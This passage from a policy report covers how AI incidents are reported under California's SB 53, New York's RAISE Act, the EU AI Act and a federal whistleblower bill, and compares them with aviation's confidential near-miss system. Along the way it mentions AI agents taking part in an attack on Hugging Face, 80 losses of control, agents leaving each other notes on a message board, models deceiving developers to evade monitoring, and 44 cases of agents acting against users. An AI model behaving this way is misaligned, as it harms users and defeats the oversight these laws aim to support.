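Apollo secured some protection against a misleading report. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work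 essential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reasonably concludes that the evaluators are credible and the work is worth doing, but that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

Employees may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and there is not enough public evidence to tell who is right. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, the dismissals could make evaluators less useful, whatever the reason for them.

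### What the law requires

Companies can withdraw voluntary promises, as Anthropic did with its pledge. California's SB 53 was enacted on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and on 1 January 2026 it became the first of these American laws to take effect. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains that the law also forbids them to lie about whether they are following it. This makes it harder for a developer to ignore a threshold secretly, but not much harder to abandon one, because it can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change within 30 days.

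Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings. The duty also covers models that a company uses only internally, because the law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it.

The definition of an incident is much narrower. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone. Another part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the July attack qualified, but the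 message board in May almost certainly did not.

A reporting deadline also starts only when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement in the Hugging Face attack one day after finding out, so a 15-day limit would not have sped up the announcement. Most of the delay came before OpenAI found out. A deadline may even give a company a small reason not to look for incidents, since it cannot be late in reporting something it has not discovered.

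SB 53 also requires large developers to send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. According to the bill's official digest, reproduced by the law firm Sidley, developers can submit these summaries confidentially. The state can therefore learn of a danger before anyone is hurt, but only if the developer has recognised it, and outsiders cannot check the assessment.

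New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours but takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties since August 2026.

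The AI Act mostly applies once a developer puts a model on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before then, so it is poorly suited to models that are never released. The Act would be easier to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offered to customers, than to the research model behind most of the July attack.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting | Models used only internally | Protection for whistleblowers |
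|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Covered, but most incidents without injury are not | Yes, for employees who work on serious safety risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Probably covered, since it largely follows California's definitions | None of its own; general state labour law applies |
| EU's AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | Mostly exempt if never put on the market | Yes, for people who report breaches of the Act |
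| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill, apparently not passed | None | Covered | Would protect employees and contractors |

Whistleblower protection is meant for employees who see a problem but fear the consequences of reporting it. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep those who use it informed.

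SB 53's protections may not cover an engineer who notices a problem but whose job has nothing to do with safety. The law also does not list outside evaluators among those an employee may report to. If Balesni and Korbak are right about why OpenAI dismissed them, the law might not have protected the conversations that led to their dismissal.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the company had broken no law. Had it been in force, it would have applied to concerns like those in the two OpenAI employees' e-mails. Employees could not sign the protection away. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

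There is little evidence so far that reporting laws have revealed a warning. The California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI relies on older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and the state learned of the 80 losses of control while investigating an attack that was already public. Associated Press reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. A court can punish a company after the harm, but other companies may act earlier if they expect the same treatment.

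### Reporting near misses in aviation

American aviation has long had a system for collecting warnings before anyone is hurt. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. A United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but no system then existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

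The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System takes reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA removes the names, looks for hazards and sends out alerts. The FAA may not use the reports to punish the people who made them, except over accidents and crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it some other way.

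People have sent in more than two million reports, so the design clearly encourages reporting. Its effect on safety is harder to measure. Fatal airline accidents became much rarer in the following decades, but airlines also introduced better training and instruments that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Nobody ran a comparable aviation system without confidential reports, so researchers cannot say how much of the improvement came from the reports. The number of reports also rises when people become more willing to report, so it is not a measure of danger either.

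AI has no equivalent, although METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 was a step towards one. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and four large developers gave METR non-public information for it. A permanent system could have accepted a report in late May from the OpenAI team that saw the message board. Other developers could then have checked whether their own agents were leaving each other notes, and OpenAI's security leaders might have read the alert before July.

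The aviation reporting system would need some changes to work for AI. There are so few leading developers that removing a company's name from a report would often not hide its identity. Pilots also mostly report their own mistakes, whereas an AI researcher may be reporting her employer's decision. She would therefore need protection from dismissal as well as from the regulator, and permission to describe what she had seen without breaking a confidentiality agreement.
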